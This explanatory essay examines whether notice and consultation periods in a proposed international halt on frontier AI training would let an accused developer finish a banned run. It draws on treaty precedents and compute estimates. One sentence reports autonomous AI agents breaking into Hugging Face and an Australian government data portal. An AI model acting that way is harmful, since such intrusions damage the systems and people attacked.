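# Risk that notice periods and consultation let a rival race ahead on AI capability

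## Notice, consultation and the fear of delay in an AI halt

A halt agreement is a treaty under which states stop training frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at the time. The halt may begin when the treaty takes effect, or only when an AI system reaches a capability trigger, a level of ability that the parties describe in advance and that obliges all of them to stop. The treaty's drafters must decide what a state may do when it suspects a breach, and how long it must wait before acting. Many treaties in other fields require a state to give notice and hold talks before it responds. In an AI halt, the accused developer could use that time to finish the model the treaty is meant to prevent, which may take only a few more weeks.

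*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), sets out a detailed proposal for a halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that believes AI far smarter than people would threaten human survival if built with anything like today's methods. They want every country inside the agreement, since otherwise only the cautious would stop. If the United States paused alone, they write, the nearest Chinese company might take about six months to catch up. A lead that short makes any suspected breach urgent, because a rival that cheats keeps developing AI while the state that keeps its word does not.

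A training run is the long computation in which a developer passes data through a model and adjusts the model until it performs well. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, usually measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. A large run takes more than a million billion billion of them. A chip cluster is a set of specialised processors, thousands of them for a frontier model, that work together on the same job. Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They determine how the model behaves, so anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run it. A checkpoint is a copy of the model that the developer saves partway through a run and can later use to resume training, on the same cluster or another.

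A treaty can limit compute or capability, and the choice affects how anyone would notice a breach. MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Outsiders can look for traces of the chips and electricity a run uses, but compute is only loosely linked to danger. Scher and colleagues set MIRI's limit low because, they concede, nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that a cap on compute does not pause progress, because better data and algorithms keep improving the models that fit under it. A capability limit is closer to what the parties fear, but the developer holds the best evidence of a breach, in a model that outsiders may never have tested.

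### Why a state may have to judge for itself

A court can decide which of two companies broke a contract. States seldom have a court that both must obey, and any substitute would struggle to settle disputes over an AI halt. The governing council in MIRI's proposal starts with two members, the United States and China. If one accuses the other, it is hard to see how the council could reach a finding. The proposal also supports independent verification by each country, on the grounds that neither trusts the other enough to rely on anyone else's inspectors.

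Enforcement has the same gap. Some researchers hope for hardware that would let each party switch off the other's AI chips, but Finke makes the more pessimistic assumption that no such hardware exists. Parties could then impose sanctions or go to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto. A state's main reason to comply would be the harm that a violation would do to its reputation. Under those conditions, the accusing state has to make its own formal finding that a developer has reached the trigger or broken the halt.

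A state that judges its own case may be wrong or may be looking for a pretext, and the procedural duties are a check on that. A duty of notice requires the accusing state to tell the other government what it believes has happened, usually with some account of the evidence. Consultation requires both governments to meet and to take the answer seriously, though not to agree. A cooling-off duty forbids any response until a fixed period has passed, even if the talks collapse early. The notice window runs from formal notice to the first response the treaty allows.

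The most obvious use of the time allowed for notice and consultation is to correct mistakes. A data centre at full load may be training a new model, or it may be doing inference, which means running a finished model for its users. Chip monitoring in MIRI's scheme has to start by telling the two apart, which is harder for a foreign intelligence service watching from outside than for an inspector on site. State officials who can show the right records might disprove a mistaken accusation in a week.

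Consultation also gives a government time to correct a breach. A company may have committed the breach without its government's knowledge, and a government that learns of the run from the notice can order the company to stop. How well this works depends on what the government can find out. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a 2026 report by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, points out that a state that cannot see what its own AI industry is doing cannot prove that it is complying. A government with a register of large chip clusters and a right to audit them could answer within days. A government with neither would have to investigate the company first, and could use up the entire window even while acting in good faith.

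Acting without consultation also risks escalation. International law permits countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts taken in response to another state's breach. If the breach never happened, the countermeasure is itself unlawful and invites retaliation. AI creates new ways to misread events. In 2026 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and into an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked what would follow if such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He found it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way, which is the kind of confusion a duty to consult before acting is meant to address.

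### Two clocks

Delay is a worry because a developer can keep advancing while diplomats talk, even if they add meetings. The treaty sets how many days are allowed for a reply and for talks, but the developer's pace depends on how many chips it has and how well they work. Its work also began well before the notice went out.

The notice window is only the second of three delays. The first is the detection delay, the time from the start of the breach until somebody finds out. The third is the implementation delay, the time sanctions or export controls need to take effect once a government has decided on them. The fear is that the three delays together will last longer than the response window, the time within which a response can still prevent the loss it is meant to prevent. Nuclear planners faced a version of this problem and measured it as breakout time, the time a state needs to produce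 enough weapon-grade material for one bomb once it decides to.

A halt has to come before the training run finishes. Once it finishes, the developer has the weights and can copy them, so closing the cluster does not undo the run. Notice might even speed up the work, because a secret project has reasons to stay small and quiet, and an accusation removes some of them. It is equally possible that the developer will lose its nerve and stop when it learns it is being watched, and logic alone does not settle which is more likely.

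Sytsma and Moon offer some theoretical support for the fear of delay. In their model, two rival states race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that performs at human level across all kinds of mental work. Each state first chooses how closely to oversee its own AI industry. Then, in each round until AGI arrives, each state may comply, race openly or cheat in secret. Detection deters cheating as long as enough time remains to punish the cheat, so the deterrent weakens as the rivals come to believe that AGI is near. This result comes from a model rather than from observing states, and it depends on the model's payoffs. It still bears directly on notice periods, because a period fixed at a set number of days takes up a growing share of the time left as AGI approaches.

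In his paper, Finke considers a different kind of notice, the warning a state gives before it withdraws from the treaty. He recommends four months, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that a party could withdraw in time to stay ahead of an outsider that had started building. He warns that the period would have to change if construction got faster.

The shortest period for notice and consultation isn't necessarily the best. Without any such period, every false alarm would turn into a confrontation between two powerful states, and errors that talks might have caught would go uncorrected. A drafter has to weigh the harm of acting on a mistake against the harm of acting too late, and both depend on facts about AI development as much as on law.

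### States A and B

A hypothetical case helps to keep the pieces together. State A and State B have both joined a halt agreement. State A concludes that a developer in State B is carrying out a forbidden training run, makes a determination and gives formal notice. The run is 60% complete. The treaty requires 60 days of consultation before State A may respond. (The two sixties are unrelated: one is a share of the work, the other a number of days.)

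State A can only estimate the first figure, perhaps from satellite pictures, electricity use or an informant, and the estimate could be badly off in either direction. State B's government may have ordered the run, chosen to ignore it, or only just learned of it. The developer knows more than either government. It can halt and keep its latest checkpoint, carry on and hope to finish before the talks end, or send the checkpoint to a second cluster that State A has not found and then let inspectors into the first.

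Whether the remaining 40% of the work fits into the 60 days depends on how fast the cluster runs and whether the developer can add chips. The treaty as described controls neither, and it doesn't specify whether the developer must stop while the governments talk. A requirement to stop during the talks, known as a standstill duty, would change the case a good deal if State A could check that the developer obeyed it.

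### Where diplomacy stands

No treaty halting frontier training appears to be in force, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for one does not yet exist. The evidence on delay therefore comes from proposals, formal models and treaties on other subjects.

The nearest thing to a live negotiation is between the United States and China. When President Trump received President Xi in Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The American and Chinese announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson welcomed further exchanges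 but named the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

An incident channel provides only notice, with no waiting period or agreed right to respond. Even the terms of that notice were still undefined in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He and other experts had in mind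 accidents and attacks, such as an agent breaking into foreign websites or a cyberattack that shuts a hospital. They did not include training runs that exceed an agreed limit, and no such limit exists.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The same day, Trump told the assembled leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*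 (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content, timing or application.

One understanding from Shenzhen is a little more specific. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This rests on his word, because no written statement after the talks contained it, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding does not cover AI training, and Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their lead.

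The two governments set 27 November for the next round of the AI dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The presidents are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, on 14 and 15 December according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The two leaders announced nothing there that amounts to one.

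## How long treaty notice and consultation take

Treaties on trade, arms control and nuclear inspection set notice periods that range from two hours to two years, largely because the notices serve different purposes. A government may give notice that it plans to leave a treaty, respond to another party's breach, or send inspectors, and a longer notice period helps a different party in each case.

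### Leaving, responding and inspecting

Notice of withdrawal protects the states that remain. Suppose State B announces that it will leave the halt agreement in twelve months. During that year its developers still may not train frontier models, and State A can negotiate or prepare for a world without the treaty. This works only if State B keeps to the rules and inspectors can confirm it. *Exiting Custom* (Helfer, 2010) explains that a state remains legally responsible for violations committed before its withdrawal takes effect. That responsibility does not guarantee compliance, and *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) points out that states do not always meet their obligations in the period before they formally leave.

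A long notice period can also outlast the government that wanted to leave. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would quit the Paris Agreement on climate change. Countries could not give notice during the agreement's first three years and then had to wait another year, so the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the election Trump lost. The United States rejoined under his successor after 107 days outside the agreement.

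Requiring notice before a response protects the accused, whether innocent or guilty. During the waiting period, the accusing state may not retaliate or stop meeting its own treaty obligations. The accused developer takes on no new duties, because it is already bound by the halt and, if the accusation is true, is already violating it.

Notice of an inspection gives the host time to hide evidence, so negotiators usually set notice periods in hours. Many states have signed an Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. It requires inspectors to give 24 hours' notice before visiting a location, or two hours if they are already at a nuclear site and want to see another building there.

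A withdrawal period can also harm the states it is meant to protect. If State A discovers that State B is cheating and its only remedy is to withdraw, State A must keep complying for another twelve months. Governments in that position have looked for a faster way out. In December 2018 the United States accused Russia of breaching the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles, and gave it 60 days to comply. When the 60 days ran out, Washington gave the six months' notice of withdrawal that the treaty required, but suspended its own obligations at once. Finke recounts that in 2023 Russia announced a suspension of New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and alleged American non-compliance, although the treaty allowed withdrawal on three months' notice. A long withdrawal period in an AI halt would therefore protect the other parties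 only if the treaty also settled when a state may suspend its obligations.

The total delay also depends on when a treaty's waiting period starts. Investment treaties often require a foreign company to wait before it takes its host state to arbitration. Oxford Public International Law's *Cooling off Period* describes a 2001 case, Lauder v Czech Republic, in which the tribunal counted the wait from the day the state received notice rather than the day of the alleged breach. On that reading, any delay in detecting a breach adds to the period the treaty prescribes.

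### Periods in existing treaties

The table covers the INF Treaty, New START and several other agreements. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted American and Soviet missile defences until the United States left it in 2002. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has its own procedure for trade disputes. The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) is the 2015 deal under which Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets default rules for treaties.

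| Provision | Purpose of the notice | Period | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, Article 56 | Withdrawal, where the treaty has no exit clause but implies a right to leave | At least 12 months | The state remains a party until the period ends |
| NPT, Article X | Withdrawal | 3 months | Notice goes to all parties and the UN Security Council, with reasons |
| ABM Treaty, Article XV | Withdrawal | 6 months | Statement of "extraordinary events" |
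| INF Treaty, Article XV | Withdrawal | 6 months | Statement of "extraordinary events" |
| New START, Article XIV | Withdrawal | 3 months | Statement of "extraordinary events" |
| Vienna Convention, Article 65 | Suspending or ending a treaty, including after a breach | At least 3 months, except in "special urgency" | An objection leads to dispute settlement |
| WTO dispute rules, Article 4 | Consultation before asking for a panel of judges | 60 days | 10 days to reply, 30 to begin talks |
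| WTO dispute rules, Article 4, urgent cases | Consultation before asking for a panel | 20 days | 10 days to begin talks |
| JCPOA, paragraph 36 | Consultation before ceasing to perform or going to the Security Council | Up to 35 days | Longer if all participants agree |
| JCPOA, paragraph 37 | Return of UN sanctions after notice to the Security Council | 30 days | Only a new resolution stops it |
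| IAEA Additional Protocol, Article 4 | Inspection | 24 hours, or 2 hours within a site under inspection | Less than 2 hours in exceptional cases |
| JCPOA, Annex I | Inspection of an undeclared site | Up to 24 days | Runs from the IAEA's request for access |

Article X of the NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, not the six months Finke gives. Two other treaties in his survey require longer notice. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires twelve months and keeps a state bound beyond that if it is at war when the period ends. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the size of warships, required two years.

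The WTO's 60-day consultation period is only the first stage of a dispute. If consultation fails, the complaining state can request a panel, whose report may take six months, or three in an urgent case. If the complaining state wins, the other state gets a "reasonable period" to change its law, for which the rules suggest up to 15 months. Only then may the WTO's members authorise retaliation. An ordinary case can take more than two years from the first request to lawful retaliation, even without an appeal. Trade negotiators could accept this delay because a tariff does roughly the same damage each month and removing it ends the damage, whereas an unlawful training run leaves behind a finished model. The urgent track, drafted with perishable goods in mind because they lose value during talks, is the better precedent for an AI halt.

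### The default rule after a breach

If a halt agreement had no procedure for breaches, the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) would provide one. Article 60 permits a state to suspend a treaty after another party's material breach, meaning a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. In a treaty with many members, this right normally belongs to a state that the breach specially affects, or to all the innocent parties acting together. But if the treaty is of a kind where one party's breach radically changes the position of every other party, any innocent party may suspend its own performance. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, and a halt on frontier training would seem to fit equally well.

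Article 65 requires a state to notify the other parties of its claim, the measure it proposes and its reasons. The state must then wait at least three months, except in cases of "special urgency", which the Convention does not define. If no party objects, the state may carry out the measure by sending the others a written instrument, as Article 67 requires. If any party objects, the parties must seek a solution by peaceful means such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration.

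An accused state has every reason to object, and Article 66 then allows twelve months to find a settlement. After that, either side may start conciliation, in which a commission has another twelve months to issue a non-binding report. (Disputes over the most fundamental norms of international law can go to the International Court of Justice instead.) If the objection came on the last day of the three-month notice period, the process could take 27 months, plus the time needed to appoint the conciliators. It is less clear whether a state must wait that long before acting. A government facing a training run already under way would plead special urgency, and its opponent would dispute the claim.

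The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, so in a dispute with China these articles would apply only so far as they reflect customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally. Hungary and Slovakia agreed before the International Court of Justice in 1997 that Articles 65 to 67 broadly do so. Their case, over a dam project on the Danube, also shows the risk of ending a treaty too early. In May 1992, Hungary gave six days' notice that it was ending their treaty because its neighbour was building works to divert the river. The Court found the termination premature because building the works was not yet a breach and the diversion did not begin until that October. A court might reason the same way about a developer that has assembled a cluster for banned training but has not started the training, unless the treaty also banned the preparations.

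A treaty's own provisions on breach take precedence over the Convention's, so negotiators of a halt agreement could replace the three months with ten days and define what counts as urgent. Finke suggests that if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI, this could amount to a "fundamental change of circumstances", a ground for ending a treaty that doesn't require a breach. A party relying on that ground would also have to go through Article 65.

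### The Iran deal, stage by stage

The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) shows how short stages add up to a long procedure. All the participants (Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union) sat on a Joint Commission that supervised the deal. Any participant that believed another was failing to meet its commitments could refer the matter to the Commission.

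The Joint Commission had 15 days to resolve the complaint. The annex in *Joint Commission*, a document from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), required it to meet within a week of a request, or within three days if a participant called the matter urgent.

If that failed, any participant could send the dispute to the foreign ministers, who had another 15 days. The complainant or the accused could also ask for a three-member Advisory Board, with one member chosen by each side and one independent member. The Board had 15 days to give a non-binding opinion, either alongside the ministers' review or instead of it, so the running total was 30 days with or without the Board.

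The Joint Commission then had up to five days to consider the Board's opinion. The notice window closed on day 35. A complainant that was still dissatisfied and regarded the failure as significant could then stop performing its own commitments, notify the UN Security Council, or both.

The response Iran had most reason to fear, the return of UN sanctions, took another month. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which gave the deal its force in the UN system, required the Council to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If the Council adopted none within 30 days of the notice, the old sanctions returned automatically, a mechanism known as snapback. This brings the total to 65 days.

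A permanent member of the UN Security Council can normally protect a friendly state by vetoing new sanctions. Under snapback, the vote was on keeping Iran's sanctions relief, so a single permanent member could restore the sanctions and no state friendly to Iran could prevent it. The same mechanism might help with an AI halt between two states that both hold vetoes, but it needs a penalty that everyone has approved in advance, and it still takes a month.

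On paper, Iran had little power to stall a complaint against it. The Joint Commission and the ministers could each extend their 15 days, but only by consensus. Iran could insist on a review by the ministers or the Board, but it could not extend the deadline for either without the complainant's consent. The Board's opinion and the final 30 days had no extension clause.

Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism That Could Lead to the Snap Back* (2020) observes that the Iran nuclear deal put no limit on the number or length of extensions to its dispute process, and relied on a reference to good faith to discourage abuse. According to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*, France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the process on 14 January 2020. The first stage of discussions was extended on 23 January and then, on 4 February, indefinitely. The three governments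 were willing to wait, and notified the Security Council only on 28 August 2025. The sanctions returned a month later, more than five and a half years after the original complaint, and Iran's nuclear programme had advanced in the meantime.

A government that has made an accusation may prefer more talks to a rupture at the deadline, particularly if the other side offers a last-minute concession. Consultation can therefore run very long even when the treaty gives the accused no right to extend it, because the accuser may keep agreeing to extensions. Capping the number of extensions would help a little, but states that all want to keep talking can usually find a way.

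Access to suspicious sites followed a separate timetable. The IAEA first had to explain its concerns to Iran and ask for clarification, which had no deadline. If the answers did not satisfy it, the agency could request access. Iran and the agency then had 14 days to agree on terms, the Joint Commission had seven more to settle the matter by a vote of five of its eight members, and Iran had three to comply. The process could therefore take 24 days from the request, compared with 24 hours under the Additional Protocol. If Iran still refused, the matter could go to the dispute procedure. If every stage ran to its limit, UN sanctions would return 89 days after the first request for access.

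The same deal set a slower first stage for complaints in the other direction. If Iran said that a remaining sanction was blocking the relief it had been promised, the rules in EEAS (2016) gave the two sides 30 working days (about six weeks) to consult, again extendable by agreement.

### What larger samples of treaties show

A few famous treaties may not be typical. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, compared exit clauses across 86 international agreements, 24 of them environmental. The sample appears to come from a larger project Koremenos was building at the time, which draws agreements at random from economics, the environment, human rights and security. Random selection matters because researchers who pick treaties by hand tend to pick the ones that made the news.

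Finke places a four-month notice period at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements, so roughly seven in ten require longer notice. Koremenos and Nau also found that notice periods tend to be longer in agreements with an enforcement problem, where each party would gain by breaking the deal while the others kept it. Longer notice makes it harder for one party to surprise the others by leaving suddenly.

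Peacock and colleagues give a fuller distribution for one field. They coded the withdrawal clauses of 619 environmental treaties signed between 1994 and 2014:

| Withdrawal notice | Share of treaties |
|---|---|
| Less than 12 months | Just over a quarter |
| Exactly 12 months | About 34% |
| More than 12 months | About 2% |
| No period stated | About 36% |

They then modelled which states signed which treaties. States were more likely to sign a treaty if it had a relatively long notice period, though such treaties are rare, or if they had already accepted similar clauses elsewhere. Habit may be part of the explanation, since government lawyers reuse wording they know and twelve months is the Vienna Convention's default. The popularity of a notice period is therefore weak evidence that anyone worked out how long it should be.

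A halt agreement has a severe enforcement problem, so its drafters might expect to include a long withdrawal period, based on the pattern in these studies. Both studies measured how long a party must stay after announcing that it will leave, so the finding doesn't apply to how long a state must wait before responding to a breach. Citing the 86 agreements to support twelve months of consultation over a suspected training run would misapply a rule meant to restrain defectors, because the delay would restrain the states harmed by the breach.

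### What AI proposals provide

Existing proposals for AI treaties cover withdrawal in more detail than how other states may respond. Finke proposes a withdrawal clause but expressly leaves aside what happens if the other parties consider a withdrawal illegitimate. *Article XV* of the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty, which comes from MIRI's side of the debate, would require a withdrawing state to give twelve months' notice and cooperate with checks during that time. Neither clause specifies how long an accusing state must consult before it may act.

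The fullest argument about this gap concerns "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario showing how the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks governments should handle advanced AI. Under the plan, the United States and China can see how all large stocks of AI chips are being used, and each can destroy the other's chips but would lose its own as a result. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan gives the two governments almost no options between watching chips and destroying them, and no procedure for deciding whether a particular kind of training is allowed.

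The essay takes an example from the scenario. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after their release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want it banned. The dispute goes up to the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and shout until they agree on a ban. The critic objects that an agreement is supposed to narrow the room for such contests, as the WTO's dispute rules do, and that a government would hesitate to put its economy at a rival's mercy without knowing what steps come before the last resort. The essay adds that the omission may be deliberate, since a procedure acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing.

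In a reply, the plan's side says its team debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better scheme. It argues that openness about research combined with mutual vulnerability already improves on the present situation, even if governments have to work out the details case by case. This is a fair defence of the plan as a whole, but it is less convincing on timing. Without a fixed period, a state could strike an hour after an accusation or spend a year on telephone calls, and its rival could not tell which to expect. Even a crude rule, such as ten days of talks after written notice, would help both sides plan.

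A treaty with a timetable would still need to define what starts it. The critic contrasts AI with nuclear deterrence, where radar stations can detect a missile launch and each side knows that the other can see it. The equivalent signal for dangerous AI might be a panel of experts who disagree. The WTO's timetable starts when a request is received and the JCPOA's starts with a referral, events that nobody can dispute. An AI treaty could start its timetable with a formal accusation, but governments would still have to decide before the deadline whether the accusation was true.

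## How much training can be finished during the notice window

Whether a notice window is too long depends on how much work the accused developer has left when the notice arrives. For a training run, one division gives a rough answer:

days left = remaining FLOP ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × 86,400)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into useful training. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data from one another or for engineers to replace failed parts. The last number is the seconds in a day.

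Suppose the run in State B needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the developer has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% utilisation. The cluster then performs about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, and the whole run takes about 145 days. When the run is 60% complete, about 58 days remain. If State A then has to consult for 60 days, the developer finishes about two days before the consultation ends.

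These figures are realistic but slightly dated. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is roughly that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Newer chips are several times faster, so 100,000 of them would finish sooner.

About 0.7% of this run can be finished during each day of talks. The WTO's 20-day urgent track would allow time for 14% of the run, the 35 days in the Iran deal 24%, and the Vienna Convention's three months 62%, enough to finish a run that was only 40% complete at the time of notice. If State A's estimate of progress is off by ten percentage points, its estimate of the finish date will be off by about two weeks.

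The hypothetical cluster would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about seven hours, so a consultation lasting days could not prevent the breach. But the developer would still be 145 days from the model it wanted, and a low limit gives State A most of that time to notice and object. A cluster of 1,000 such chips would take a month to reach the limit.

### Hurrying, or settling for less

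A developer that receives notice can change the terms of the division. The table starts from the same run at 60% complete.

| What happens on the day of notice | Days left |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 58 |
| The developer doubles its chips | 29 |
| The developer doubles its chips, but utilisation falls to 30% | 39 |
| The developer settles for 80% of the planned run | 29 |
| The developer doubles its chips and settles for 80% | 14 |
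| The developer loses half its chips | 116 |

The third row is probably more realistic than the second, because chips in another building exchange data more slowly and engineers need time to reorganise a run around them.

The extra chips would have to exist already. Finke bases his notice period on the record construction time, which was about four months according to the Epoch AI data he cites. In the same data, the fastest plan for a gigawatt site, the largest class, allows twelve months. A developer would therefore miss a 60-day window if it started building on the day of notice, but not if it already had a second site nearly ready.

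Many developers can temporarily move chips from other work to a final training run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* finds that final training runs account for a minority of companies' spending on research and development compute. Much of the rest presumably goes to experiments that a developer in a hurry could postpone. The developer could also divert chips from serving customers. Epoch AI believes developers can add new chips in the middle of a run with some engineering effort.

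The possibility that State B would buy the chips can't easily be ruled out. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twenty times the size of the hypothetical cluster. State B would still need somewhere to install and power them, and it might move them to a site State A has not found.

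### How long frontier runs last

The 145 days in the example are within the range developers might sensibly choose. Epoch AI found that training time grew by about 1.4 times a year for 38 large language models published since 2020, all among the five largest by compute when they appeared. In its older series, which covers notable models of every kind since 2010, training time grew by 1.2 times a year.

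This lengthening may stop for an economic reason. A developer that commits to a very long run is stuck with the methods and chips it started with, while a rival that starts later can use better ones and may still finish first. Epoch AI estimates on this basis that the longest worthwhile run is about 8.6 months, with a plausible range of 6 to 14, and expects frontier developers to reach that length around 2027. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a critical post, compared the underlying model with past runs. It found that their lengths were consistent with all but the shortest of the model's upper limits, but that the data did not support the model's account of how researchers choose a length. The estimate of about nine months is therefore better treated as a guess about incentives than as a firm limit.

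Longer training runs help the accusing state, because 60 days is 41% of a 145-day run but only 23% of one lasting 8.6 months. However, computing power is growing faster than run length, which hurts the accusing state. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If run length grows only 1.4 times a year, the compute a developer uses per day must grow about 3.6 times. At that rate, a run that takes 145 days on this year's frontier cluster would take about 41 days on next year's, so a developer could finish it within the 60-day window. A halt might slow that growth, since nobody could legally train on the largest clusters, but companies would keep buying chips for inference unless the treaty stopped them.

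All of this concerns pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. There are few public figures on how long this second stage takes, and Epoch AI's older series excludes models fine-tuned from existing ones. The formula also fits this stage less well, because much of the computation goes into generating attempts and the chips are idle more of the time.

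Some indirect evidence comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, outside evaluators who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic learned of three unreleased models that finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. These finishing dates don't show how long each run took, since the runs may have overlapped. But they suggest that a busy developer could have a model finishing in almost any 60-day window, even if it doesn't hurry.

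### What an unfinished run is worth

A checkpoint saved partway through training is already a working model, but the calculation so far has treated finishing as all or nothing. If a response stops State B's developer on day 30, the developer still has a model trained with about 81% of the planned compute.

The last part of a training run also tends to improve a model less than the first. Researchers often approximate the error that training can still remove as proportional to a small negative power of the amount of data used. If the exponent were -0.3, stopping after 60% of the data would leave that error about 17% higher than finishing the run.

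A checkpoint from the middle of a training run usually performs worse than it could, because developers make large adjustments to the model for most of the run and stabilise it with smaller ones towards the end. That final phase takes a small part of the total time, so a developer that expects inspectors in three weeks could start it early, have a respectable model at 70% of the planned compute, and then begin reinforcement learning on it.

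The missing 40% of compute can also be measured by how long better methods would take to make up for it. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress multiplies what a given amount of compute can achieve by about three each year. At that rate, 60% of the compute would match the full run after five or six months of better methods, or after three to nine months across Epoch AI's range of estimates. This is rough, since a model sized for a long run doesn't get the most out of a short one, but it suggests that the last 58 days are worth months rather than years of progress.

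Whether those months matter depends on when in the training run the dangerous ability first appears. If it appears at 50% of the run, State A is already too late when it gives notice, however short the consultation. If it appears at 95%, a response on day 45 would still prevent it if the response took effect within five days. State A is unlikely to know which case it is in, and the developer may not know either until it tests the checkpoint.

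### From days to capability growth

The formula describes one run. The most widely used measure of the whole field's pace is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long a human expert takes to do each task in a large set, mostly of software work. It then has an AI agent attempt the tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a human expert four hours, however long the agent itself spends on them.

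If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(window ÷ doubling time) during a notice window:

| Window | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 17 | 8 | 3.3 |

All three doubling times derive from METR's data and differ mainly in the models they cover. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives 89 days for models released since 2024. METR's original estimate was seven months for models from 2019 to 2025. Globaia, a website that charts METR's figures, gives 129 days (slightly over four months) as of April 2026 for models since 2023.

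The choice of growth rate makes little difference over a two-month consultation but a large one over a twelve-month wait. In a year, a four-hour horizon grows to about 13 hours at the slowest rate and nearly 70 at the fastest.

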